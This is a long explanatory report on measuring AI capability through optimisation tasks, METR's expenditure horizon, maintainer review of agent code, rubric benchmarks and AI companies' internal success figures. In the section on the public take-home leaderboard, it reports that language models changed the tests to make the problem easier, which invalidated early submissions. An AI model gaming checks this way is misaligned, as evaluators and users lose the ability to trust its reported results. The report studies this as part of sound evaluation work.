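An optimisation task asks for a program that runs faster or uses fewer resources than the current one, and the score is the running time or resource use. If one correct program takes 1,500 steps and another takes 1,000, both get the same mark on a pass-or-fail coding test, but the second scores better on an optimisation task. A larger budget stops helping on a pass-or-fail task once the solution passes, whereas an optimisation task sets no maximum score. There is usually a limit that no solution can beat, but it is often unknown.

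Anthropic has used a task of this kind since early 2024 to hire performance engineers, who make AI models train and run faster. More than 1,000 applicants have completed it. They were allowed to use AI, so each stronger Claude model made the test less informative about the applicants themselves. In *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (2026), Tristan Hume, who designed the test, describes how he kept changing it.

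### The chip and the starting program

Hume wrote a simulator for an imaginary chip that resembles TPUs, Google's AI chips. Applicants receive a program that runs correctly but slowly on this chip. They try to make it finish in fewer clock cycles, the chip's basic units of time.

The program moves 256 numbers down a branching tree for 16 rounds. In each round, it scrambles each number with a fixed series of arithmetic operations, then sends it left or right depending on whether the result is odd or even, according to Mintlify's *Welcome to the Performance Challenge*, a guide to the public version.

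The public version's starting program handles one number at a time and gives the chip one instruction per cycle. It takes 147,734 cycles, or about 36 for each of the 4,096 moves. *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (2026) reports that the chip can perform up to 12 ordinary arithmetic operations in a single cycle, along with six more that each work on eight numbers together, two reads from memory, two writes, and one operation that controls the program's flow. An applicant speeds up the program mainly by processing numbers in groups of eight and rearranging the work so that little of this capacity goes unused.

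Hume originally gave applicants four hours. He wanted a wide spread of scores and a task deep enough that even strong applicants wouldn't finish everything, and he avoided problems that depend on a single insight.

By his account, the test worked well for a year and a half. One applicant scored far above the rest and, soon after joining, found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from university. These hires are only limited evidence that the test worked, because Anthropic can't see how well the people it rejected would have done.

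### How Claude overtook the applicants

By May 2025, more than half of the applicants would have scored higher by handing the whole test to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hume then tried an early version of Claude Opus 4, which scored higher than almost everyone had in four hours.

The problem still had more depth than anyone could explore in four hours. Hume therefore looked for the point where Opus 4 began to struggle and made that the start of version 2. The new starting program took 18,532 cycles, according to Mintlify, about an eighth of the public version's figure. Hume also added features to the chip and removed its multiple processor cores, which Claude already knew how to use. He cut the time limit to two hours, mainly because applicants had trouble finding a free four-hour slot, which delayed hiring by weeks.

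Version 2 lasted several months. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 reached Anthropic's passing score in under an hour, then stopped because it concluded, as most people do, that the chip's memory was too slow to allow further gains. When Hume told the model what cycle count was possible, it found a way around the problem. By the two-hour mark it had matched the best human result, which came from an applicant who had relied heavily on Claude 4.

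Hume's hint was valuable because a solver who knows that a better solution exists has a reason to keep looking. But Anthropic then ran the test in a more rigorous automated setup, where Opus 4.5 beat the results humans had reached in two hours and kept improving with more time.

An applicant's best strategy was now to let Claude do the test. Hume didn't want to ban AI, because a ban would be hard to enforce and engineers use AI at work. He also decided against requiring applicants to do much better than Claude alone. People typically spend half of the two hours understanding the problem, so they would always be trying to catch up with what Claude had already done.

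Hume based his first replacement on a difficult piece of real work, which was to transpose data (swap its rows and columns) without several operations competing for the same part of memory. Opus 4.5 found that it could transpose the whole calculation instead, which Hume hadn't thought of. He changed the task to rule this out, and the model no longer found the best solution. But when he gave it more thinking time, it solved that version too. Engineers have struggled with this problem on many kinds of chip, so its training data probably included plenty of similar work.

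Hume then looked for a much less familiar problem. The current test is a set of puzzles inspired by the programming games of the studio Zachtronics. The puzzles use a tiny instruction set, and a solution scores better the fewer instructions it uses. In one of the Zachtronics games, each chip holds only about ten instructions and one or two stored values, so players have to keep information in odd places, such as the position of the next instruction to run. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle Hume tried. He also had colleagues who knew the problem less well than he did check that they could still beat the model.

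Hume reports that scores on the puzzles match the quality of applicants' previous work, though he gives no figures. He is less happy that the test no longer resembles the job, and writes that realism "may be a luxury we no longer have". The puzzles instead test whether someone can handle a new kind of problem.

No public result shows whether a later model has beaten the puzzles. TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026), from the end of October, mentions only Opus 4.5's failure, and several stronger models have since replaced Opus 4.5. The manager in the headline, Rieseberg, runs a different team at Anthropic. His *Hunger beats tenure* (2026) explains that he stopped using coding interviews in October because small programming challenges no longer predicted who would do well.

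### What the cycle counts show

Anthropic released the original test for anyone to try without a time limit. It starts from the slow program but uses version 2's chip, so its results can be compared with version 2's. The first six results below are Anthropic's. The last two are single runs from *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, which describes a public leaderboard run by the investment firm Paradigm.

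| Model | Working conditions | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours | 2,164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Casual session | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 hours | 1,579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Many more than 2 hours | 1,548 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours, improved scaffold | 1,363 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 hours | 1,378 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4 hours | 999 |

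The best human two-hour result was about 1,790 cycles. If Anthropic had made that the pass mark, every result in the table except the first would have been a pass, and the later models would have looked identical. Because the score was open-ended, the test could still be used to compare models after it was no longer useful for comparing applicants.

Running time and scaffold also affect the score. Running Opus 4.5 for 11.5 hours instead of two reduced its cycle count by 6%, and the improved scaffold with a long run reduced it by another 8%. Sonnet 4.5 beat Opus 4.5's two-hour result, but only by working much longer. Opus 4.8 came close to its predecessor's best result in three hours.

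*Anthropics Compiler Challenge* shows that an apparent limit on how far the cycle count can fall may be misleading. The program makes 512 grouped lookups in the tree, and each one needs eight reads from memory. The chip can do two reads per cycle, so these 4,096 reads seem to need at least 2,048 cycles. Opus 4's best result is just above that figure, and this is probably the barrier at which Opus 4.5 first stopped trying to lower the count.

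The program can get past this barrier by making fewer lookups. At the top of the tree there is only one possible value, so the program doesn't need to look it up. One level down there are two, and the program can keep both at hand and use arithmetic to choose between them. The number of values doubles at each level, so this method eventually takes more time than it saves. Replacing 280 of the 512 lookups leaves 1,856 reads, which take only 928 cycles.

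A program that finishes in about 1,000 cycles has to keep nearly every part of the chip constantly busy. If the minimum were 950 cycles, Fable 5 would be within about 5% of it, and even a much stronger model would have little room to improve. An optimisation task can therefore saturate much as a pass-or-fail test does, but evaluators may not notice because they don't know where the limit is.

Fable 5's result is also hard to compare with earlier ones because people have been discussing the test in public since January 2026. *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* explained a 1,218-cycle solution in February, four months before Fable 5 came out. The model may have learned some of the tricks from explanations like this. Fable 5 also may not hold the overall record, since Hume wrote in January that the fastest human solution was far ahead of Claude's, but he didn't publish the number.

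On the first day, every submission below 1,300 cycles was invalid because language models had changed the tests to make the problem easier. Paradigm now uses submitted code only to generate the chip's instructions. It then runs those instructions with its own software on nine new sets of numbers and scores the submission by its worst result.

### Choosing tasks that a model fails

Hume chose version 2's starting point and the puzzles by looking for things the latest Claude model couldn't do. Benchmark designers often do something similar. Pigott, for example, required the 100 tasks in ExpertCrowd-SWE to be difficult for current models. Selecting tasks this way quickly makes a test hard, but it also biases comparisons against whichever model the designer used.

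Suppose models A and B each pass half of a large pool of tasks. Model A always passes a third of them, never passes another third, and has an even chance on the rest. A designer runs A once and keeps only the tasks it failed, which are all those it never passes and half of those where its chance is even. If A tries the remaining tasks again, it will pass about 17%. If B's strengths are unrelated to A's, B will still pass 50%, so two equally good models will appear to be 33 percentage points apart.

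The bias disappears if exactly the same tasks are difficult for both models. Real models' failures overlap a lot but not completely, so some bias remains. This was harmless for Hume because he wanted to compare people. But it could change the ranking on a public leaderboard, so the designer should say which models they used to select the tasks.

Selecting tasks that a model fails also selects broken tasks. Suppose 5% of the tasks in a pool are impossible and a model passes 90% of the others. For every 1,000 tasks, it will fail 50 broken ones and 95 sound ones, so 34% of the tasks in a test made only of its failures would be broken. This may help explain why OpenAI found serious faults in more than half of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 had not solved consistently. Hume's check that colleagues could outperform Claude on the puzzles helps protect against including broken tasks.

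A single failure doesn't show how long a task will stay difficult, either. Opus 4.5 solved the transposition task as soon as it had more time to think. In 2023, Hume wrote an interview question meant to depend less on knowledge, but Claude 3 Opus solved the first part and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the second. A more careful designer would give the model several attempts and a large budget before calling a task hard.

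Tasks can also be hard for reasons that have little to do with useful work. Hume says that performance engineers at Anthropic now spend their time debugging difficult problems, designing systems, checking that those systems are correct, and simplifying code that Claude wrote. These skills are hard to test objectively in two hours. A puzzle with ten instructions is easy to score, but solving one is little direct evidence that someone can do that work.

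A model that fails unusual puzzles may still be very good at everyday optimisation. *How we made claude.ai 3x faster in two weeks* (Wang, Attard and G., 2026) describes how Anthropic staff used Claude to speed up the company's website and desktop app. At the 75th percentile, the time before a user could start typing on a newly loaded page fell from 3.1 seconds to 0.55. The staff had clear measurements, and users were already complaining that the product was slow. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from Claude's skill, from the staff's direction, and from problems that any competent team could have fixed.

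### Why people caught up on RE-Bench

Evaluators can judge the size of an improvement by comparing it with what people achieve with the same resources. METR did this in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems on which agents and human experts each tried to get the best result they could. The agents did better when given two hours per problem, but the experts overtook them when both had eight.

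Agents can write and run many versions of a program in the time a person takes to read the instructions. But the agents' progress slowed sooner than people's, so which group scored higher depended on how long they were given. People led at eight hours, but that result no longer describes the best models well, since Claude Opus 4.6 usually matched the average eight-hour human attempt on four of the seven problems.

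METR has since used an "apple-picking" model to explain why an agent's progress can slow down like this. In the model, possible improvements are apples, and an agent can reach only the low branches. It picks those apples quickly and cheaply, but running it again won't help much because the rest are too high. A person picks more slowly but can also reach higher branches. An agent might therefore achieve more than a person with the first $1,000 but much less with the next $10,000.

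### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR turned this crossing point into a measure called the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an agent and a person would improve a solution by the same amount. The agent would improve it more than the person on smaller budgets, but less on larger ones.

Finding the horizon requires two curves. One shows how much an agent has improved the solution after each dollar spent, including the cost of running the model and the computers it uses for experiments. The other shows the same thing for people. If people need $2,500 for every 1% improvement, the horizon is the budget x at which

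agent's improvement in percent = x / 2,500.

For example, an agent might improve the solution by 2% with its first $1,000, when a person would need $5,000 to do the same. If the agent then finds nothing more, a person catches up at $5,000, so the expenditure horizon is $5,000. METR also proposes measuring the largest saving, which here is $4,000.

This differs from METR's time horizon in two ways. The time horizon turns every result into a pass or a fail, which discards information when one solution is only slightly better than another. It also doesn't fully specify how much money or computing power the agent and the person may use, and on a research problem those limits can determine who does better.

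The expenditure horizon exists only if the agent's progress eventually slows more than the person's. If an agent stays ahead at every budget, the curves never cross again, and METR would have to report something else, such as the agent's cost for each further 1% improvement.

### The first estimates from NanoGPT

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight powerful graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two. Some of the ideas have been useful elsewhere. Developers later used Muon, a training method invented for the contest, to train large models such as Kimi K2.

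By April, four of the records credited an AI agent alongside a person. In an analysis that month, METR judged the agents' ideas fairly shallow, but said the same of many recent human ideas. One agent discovered that the software had been ignoring a setting for months. Such records are poor evidence of an agent's overall ability, because the list contains only successes and doesn't show how much was spent on failures. METR therefore ran agents itself.

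METR first had to estimate what human progress costs. Two leading contributors said they had spent about 142 hours on six records that together cut training time by 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. Most of that time went on ideas that failed. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind every record from its code and discussion. This gave 10 hours for each 1%, which METR raised to 16 because the model had underestimated the six records whose times METR could check. At $150 an hour, 16 hours cost $2,400, which METR rounded up to $2,500.

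The two estimates support each other less than they seem to, because METR used the contributors' answers to correct the model's estimates. Both also leave out some of the work. One contributor spent about 500 hours thinking about the contest and discussing ideas, on top of the time for individual records, while METR's estimate for everyone's work on all 82 records is 1,650 hours.

METR then had six agents start from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days and use 32 graphics processors. In most runs, 70% to 90% of the money went on experiments. METR thinks its setup was wasteful but that a more efficient one wouldn't change the horizons dramatically.

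Training time varies a little from run to run, so an agent that tries hundreds of small changes will find some that look faster by luck. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions. METR ran each apparent improvement at least 40 more times, and all the gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. Claude Opus 4.8 had a real improvement of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 one of about 1%. METR put the agents' expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300, with Opus 4.8 the highest.

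These figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the assumed cost of human work changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold and reverses the order of the two models. The highest figure is above the $10,000 limit for a run, so it presumably depends on assuming that the agent would have found nothing more. The improvement at the crossing point is steadier in the upper part of the range. For Opus 4.8, it is about 1.3% if human work costs $2,500 for each 1% of improvement, and 1.4% if it costs $10,000. I would therefore give more weight to the measured improvement than to the horizon.

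### What a 1% improvement is worth

The same percentage improvement can take very different amounts of work. Before record 19 of the NanoGPT contest, each 1% improvement cost about $200 of human time, because contributors could copy known methods from elsewhere. Later records cost about 12 times as much for the same gain. For the same reason, the sizes of the big improvement to Anthropic's website and the 1.5% improvement to NanoGPT are weak evidence of which was harder. The website had obvious room for improvement, while dozens of people had already worked on NanoGPT.

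The owners of a program may not want to keep every change that makes it faster. The maintainer of the NanoGPT contest reviewed the changes from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and would have accepted about 70% of the ideas. These accounted for only 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. One rejected change stopped training as soon as the model reached the target, which works only for this exact target. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading training data, but most of the other changes were small adjustments to settings that would be less useful for other models.

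The starting point also affects the result. METR first tried an older NanoGPT record, but the agents appeared to know some of the improvements people had made after it. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements". Starting from a newer record reduces this problem, but other agents may already have found many of the easy improvements by then. Record 78 included some of those agents' work, which probably made the agents being tested look weaker.

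The July estimates also leave out the strongest models. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. METR also did not measure people and agents working together, which is how most researchers use AI.

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* includes those newer models in 153 runs on a related contest to improve the training method. Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap between the starting solution and the human record, compared with 53.6% for Opus 5, 39.4% for Opus 4.8 and 8.1% for GPT-5.5. These percentages can't be converted into expenditure horizons without knowing what the human work cost, but they suggest METR's estimates are already out of date.

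Fable 5's lead over Opus 5 is partly due to its longer working time. Its best result took 8.7 days, while Opus 5's took 2.9. Prime Intellect's 24-hour scores imply that Fable 5 had closed about 41% of the gap by then and Opus 5 about 36%. Fable 5's lead therefore grew from about 5 points after the first day to 28 at the end of the runs.

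## Expert grading of work that automatic tests cannot judge

The maintainer of the NanoGPT contest would have turned down about 30% of the agents' ideas, even though they made training faster. Most large software projects have maintainers, who read each proposed change, called a pull request, and decide whether to merge it into the official code. They care about qualities that hidden tests rarely check, such as readability and documentation. Evaluators have begun to ask experts to judge agents' work in a similar way, first in software and then in research.

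### Working code that still needs repairs

METR's August 2025 *Research Update* compares automatic tests with expert grading. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large projects, the JavaScript library stdlib-js and the Python testing tool hypothesis. The maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. METR first graded the agent's solutions with the developers' own tests, which the agent could not see.

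The agent passed these tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 solutions, each from a different issue. None was ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests.

| Problem | Solutions that failed the tests (11) | Solutions that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
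| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality problems | 64% | 50% |

Every solution had at least three of the five problems. Apart from the first, the problems were about as common in solutions that passed as in those that failed.

One of the issues was a request for a function that extracts a piece of a text by counting visible characters, so that an emoji made of several codes counts as one. The developers' version stops reading when it reaches the end of the piece. The agent's version first finds every character boundary in the text, even if the piece is very short. A test that compares only the output doesn't detect this wasted work.

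METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing solution mergeable, about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on an average issue. This is a rough judgement by METR's staff, who did not maintain either project. Both projects also have hundreds of contributors and unusually strict standards.

Four solutions are too few to conclude that code that passes its tests is never mergeable. If reviewers accepted half of such solutions, they would still reject all four about 6% of the time.

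### What maintainers would merge

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) describes a larger study, for which METR recruited four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The changes came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

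Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's hidden tests. METR counted changes that failed the tests as rejected, and used the other 31 reviews to check this assumption. The maintainers found that the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one of the 27 tasks involved.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged years before. They accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore have an adjusted score of 50%.

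After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were 24 points lower on average than the automatic ones. Based on METR's figures, the maintainers accepted about 37% of the AI changes that had passed the tests, or 55% after the adjustment. At the adjusted rate, maintainers would reject nearly half of the solutions that SWE-bench counts as successes.

METR's confidence intervals understate the uncertainty in the size of the gap because METR calculated them as if the 68% were exact. With only 47 reviews, the true figure could be from about 55% to 81%, which would put the gap between roughly 18 and 30 points. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that maintainers never accept bad work. If they accepted 10% of the unacceptable changes, the share of passing changes that were good enough would be 47% instead of 55%.

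METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. The models had one attempt at each task, while human contributors usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it. The human fixes in the study had already been through that process.

Maintainers' judgments can also rank models differently from automatic tests. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on nearly the same number of the 95 tasks (60, 61 and 63). But the maintainers found that GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models, and that Sonnet 4.5 had improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality. Opus 4 passed the tests on nine more tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its changes.

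METR's study shows that automatic tests overstate how much of the models' code is ready to use, but it doesn't establish that they overstate how fast models are improving. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic scores, with a standard error of 5.5. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that had been the best available at release. In scikit-learn, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the automatic ones.

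### Turning a maintainer's judgement into a score

Maintainers write down their standards in advance for FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. This way, they don't have to review solutions from each new model. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first edition, released in June 2026, which has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 developers from those projects wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each.

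Each task has a rubric of weighted criteria. Some criteria are "blockers", which a change must meet before the maintainer would merge it. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, so a working solution with poor style might score 70%.

Programs, not the maintainers, grade the solutions. They run hidden tests and the project's own style checks, and enforce limits on how many files and lines the agent may change. They also run the agent's new tests on the original code, where those tests should fail, because tests that pass there can't be detecting the problem the agent was supposed to fix.

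A language model grades qualities that a program can't measure, such as readability, by comparing the code with the maintainer's written description. On tasks with many valid solutions, a language model also adapts the hidden tests to the names and wording in the agent's code. This reduces the risk of overly strict tests like those that OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro.

One task comes from jsonschema, a C++ program. The agent has to write a function that prints warnings and use it for every warning in the code. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if the maintainers later changed where warnings go, only the first line would go to the new place. This is a blocker under the rubric, so the solution scores zero.

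A human reviewer would probably ask for a small correction and then accept the change. A score of zero is reasonable as a measure of whether the code is ready to merge, but it gives little indication of how much work remains. METR's maintainers also rated how close each change was to being mergeable. On average, they rated the human-written fixes about 90% of the way there, even though they would have merged only 68% of them.

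Cognition checks each rubric before using it. The rubric's author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference to see whether the rubric rejects it. Devin looks for further ways to cheat. The author must also write four solutions whose scores range from 0 to 100%, to confirm that the rubric separates better work from worse. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher review every task, and researchers solve a random subset themselves.

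These steps test whether a rubric reflects its author's judgement. They are weaker evidence that another maintainer of the same project would agree with that judgement, and Lu and colleagues don't report how often independent maintainers reach the same verdict.

Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement in grading accuracy over other benchmarks, but they describe it in two ways. In one place they call it a reduction in false positives (wrong solutions that pass) compared with SWE-Bench Pro. Elsewhere they include correct solutions that fail, and compare with leading benchmarks in general. Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't easily check either claim.

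At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, 34.3% on the 100 hardest and 51.8% on all 150. Because each set contains the smaller ones, these figures imply about 55% on the middle 50 tasks and 87% on the easiest 50, assuming the same reasoning setting was best on every set. The easiest third of the benchmark was already fairly close to saturation. The strict rubrics made scores more meaningful, but the headline score was low mostly because the tasks were selected for difficulty.

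Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes an updated edition that still combines hidden tests with maintainers' rubrics. In October 2026, Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, which also measures whether a maintainer would merge the code. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it in November, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published with the model. Because the edition changed, the difference between that score and any of Opus 4.8's June scores is not reliable evidence of progress.

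### Research and analysis

Research often has no tests to pass, and even the right question may be unclear. Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's capability index.

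A pass-or-fail test with that standard as the pass mark would have given all six models a zero and hidden the 17-point gap between the top two. But someone at Epoch AI would have had to improve every piece Fable 5.2 produced, so its 82% average doesn't mean it could take over 82% of the work.

The models did better when the standard was lower or the work was more clearly defined. Two Claude models performed at the level of a contractor when analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

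METR (2026) saw a similar contrast in June, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 before release. The model succeeded on some difficult software tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

In OpenAI's GDPval, experts compare a model's work with a professional's work on the same assignment and choose the better one, so no one has to define an acceptable standard. The experts don't know which work is the model's, which protects against prejudice for or against AI. But the result depends on how good the professional's work is. A model that wins half of the comparisons has matched the professionals, whether their work was excellent or barely usable. METR suspects that its warning about inferring real-world usefulness from SWE-bench scores also applies to GDPval-AA, a variant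 of GDPval.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results on two kinds of judgement task alongside METR's longer, automatically graded tasks. In one kind of judgement task, models design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers grade. Newsroom America, summarising an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's employees considered none of the evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

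Those two statements conflict if "the bar" means that an evaluation is useful, but not if it means a lower standard, such as a competent first draft. Either way, the grades have risen, but the reports don't support the claim that AI can already design evaluations METR would use.

The pace of this kind of progress is also hard to measure from grades. METR can calculate a doubling time from measurements in hours, but the distance between "clearly below" and "borderline above" has no unit. Matt Putz, who worked on the METR study, expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish.

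In METR's other judgement task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress* (Todd, 2026) describes a similar benchmark, LMCA, from the nonprofit Redwood Research. Experts and models score more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, and the benchmark measures how well their scores agree. If the trend since 2023 continues, Todd expects models to match human experts in the first half of 2028.

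Todd argues that people confuse AI being worse at a kind of work with AI improving slowly at it. In one of his examples, GPT-5.4 could not complete any task on a benchmark of realistic legal work in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. He accepts that AI may be improving more slowly than average at research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing, though probably still fast.

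The LMCA trend is useful evidence for this view. But unlike a maths test, LMCA takes marks off a model for disagreeing with the experts even when the model's judgement is better. It can therefore show models approaching the experts' judgement but can't easily show them surpassing it.

### Cost and disagreement

FrontierCode's 150 tasks took at least 6,000 hours to write, at 40 hours each. That is more than twice the time people spent on the attempts behind METR's original time horizons, but Cognition can then grade any number of models automatically. It runs each model five times on each task at every reasoning setting, which produces 750 solutions per setting. If maintainers needed 20 minutes to review each solution, reviewing one model at one setting would take 250 hours.

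Studies in which people do every review therefore tend to be small. METR's maintainers covered 95 tasks, which gives a model's adjusted score a standard error of about 6 points. A difference between two models would have to be about 17 points to be statistically significant, though comparing them task by task could detect a smaller one. Automatic scores on all 500 tasks can detect a difference of about 5 points.

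Adding reviewers helps only modestly. Suppose each maintainer has an independent 68% chance of accepting any good change. A majority of three maintainers will then accept it 76% of the time, but this requires three times as many reviews. Voting helps even less if the 68% is an average over some good changes that nearly every maintainer likes and others that nearly every maintainer dislikes.

Standards can also change. METR thinks open-source projects may judge code differently as agents write and review more of it. Documentation might matter less if agents can understand code without it, although METR considers this somewhat unlikely because such standards become more useful as projects grow. If maintainers became stricter while models improved, acceptance rates could stay flat and hide the progress. Evaluators could detect this by including a few of the same old solutions in every round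 of reviews and checking whether the grades for them change.

### When a model does the grading

Language models can apply a rubric cheaply and as often as needed, but they introduce biases. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. A benchmark that uses one company's model as the grader could therefore favour that company's models.

Even a small grader preference for one model can change a ranking. Suppose models A and B each produce acceptable work half the time, and the grader accepts 90% of the acceptable work from both. If it also accepts 20% of A's unacceptable work but 10% of B's, A will score 55% and B 50%. Adding tasks would make this false lead look more certain, because it would reduce random error but not the bias.

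FrontierCode limits the problem by using ordinary programs wherever it can. Language models still judge code quality and adapt some tests to fit an agent's code, and a model adapting a test could remove a check that the code should have failed. Evaluators can measure such errors by having experts regrade a random sample without seeing the grades the model gave. They can also repeat the grading with models from different companies. If the ranking changes with the grader, the benchmark can't show which model is best.

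AI companies could also use model graders in training. METR suggests that the gap between automatic tests and human review may be temporary if language models can provide useful rewards for documentation, readability and other subjective qualities. This training might produce code that maintainers prefer, but it might also teach models to write code that a particular grader scores highly. A benchmark with a similar grader would then overstate the improvement.

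## Benchmark results compared with work inside AI companies

AI companies can also measure agents on the tasks their own staff give them. These tasks include the vague requests, private code and changing goals that benchmarks usually leave out. But nobody has written a grader for these tasks or timed a person doing them, so the company has to estimate the difficulty and the outcome afterwards.

### How OpenAI scores delegated tasks

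OpenAI published measurements of this kind in September 2026 and updated them in November. The September analysis covered sessions in which members of OpenAI's research organisation used coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would probably take a person.

OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which can change the reported success rate. If 40 of 100 sessions clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

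People often helped the agents along the way. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band involved at least one human intervention. The November figures count only the tasks that agents completed without help, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
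|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These two definitions can produce very different scores. An agent that completes 60% of its tasks, but needs help with half of those, scores 60% by one and 30% by the other. An intervention doesn't always mean the agent would have failed. A researcher may step in because a quick correction saves time, or because the goal has changed.

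Success rates also vary by type of work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. These figures cover August to mid-October.

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better models may not explain the whole rise since March. If researchers gave agents only those two types of work, and the success rates stayed at 79% and 25%, raising the share of monitoring from 10% to 40% would lift overall success from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. However, OpenAI found in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks. If tasks within each time band also became harder, the figures understate the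 improvement.

OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its researchers' agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, and that by October the figure was 5.7 per researcher. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, points out that this measures running time rather than productivity. Several agents can run at once, and an agent that works all night on an idea adds the same running time whether or not the idea succeeds.

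### Google's and Anthropic's figures

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The report also found that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development while people remained involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute to the work.

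Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. In one example, Claude diagnoses a broken data pipeline, repairs and tests it, then asks an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

| Company | Work included | What counts | Result |
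|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delegated tasks of 2 to 4 hours | The agent succeeds without help | 46% |
| Google DeepMind | Code changes | No person steers or contributes | About 12% |
| Anthropic | AI research and development, weighted by human working time | Claude does most of the task under supervision | 26% |

These percentages can't be used to rank the companies because each company counts different things. Suppose an agent does a three-hour repair after an engineer corrects it once. OpenAI wouldn't count this as an unassisted success, Google would count it as a change that a person steered, and Anthropic could count it as work that Claude led.

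The three measures also divide by different totals. If researchers delegated a fifth of their work and agents completed 46% of that without help, agents would be doing about 9% of all the work alone. Anthropic also weights tasks by time. If Claude led one eight-hour task and people led eight one-hour tasks, Claude would have led 50% of the work by time but only one task in nine.

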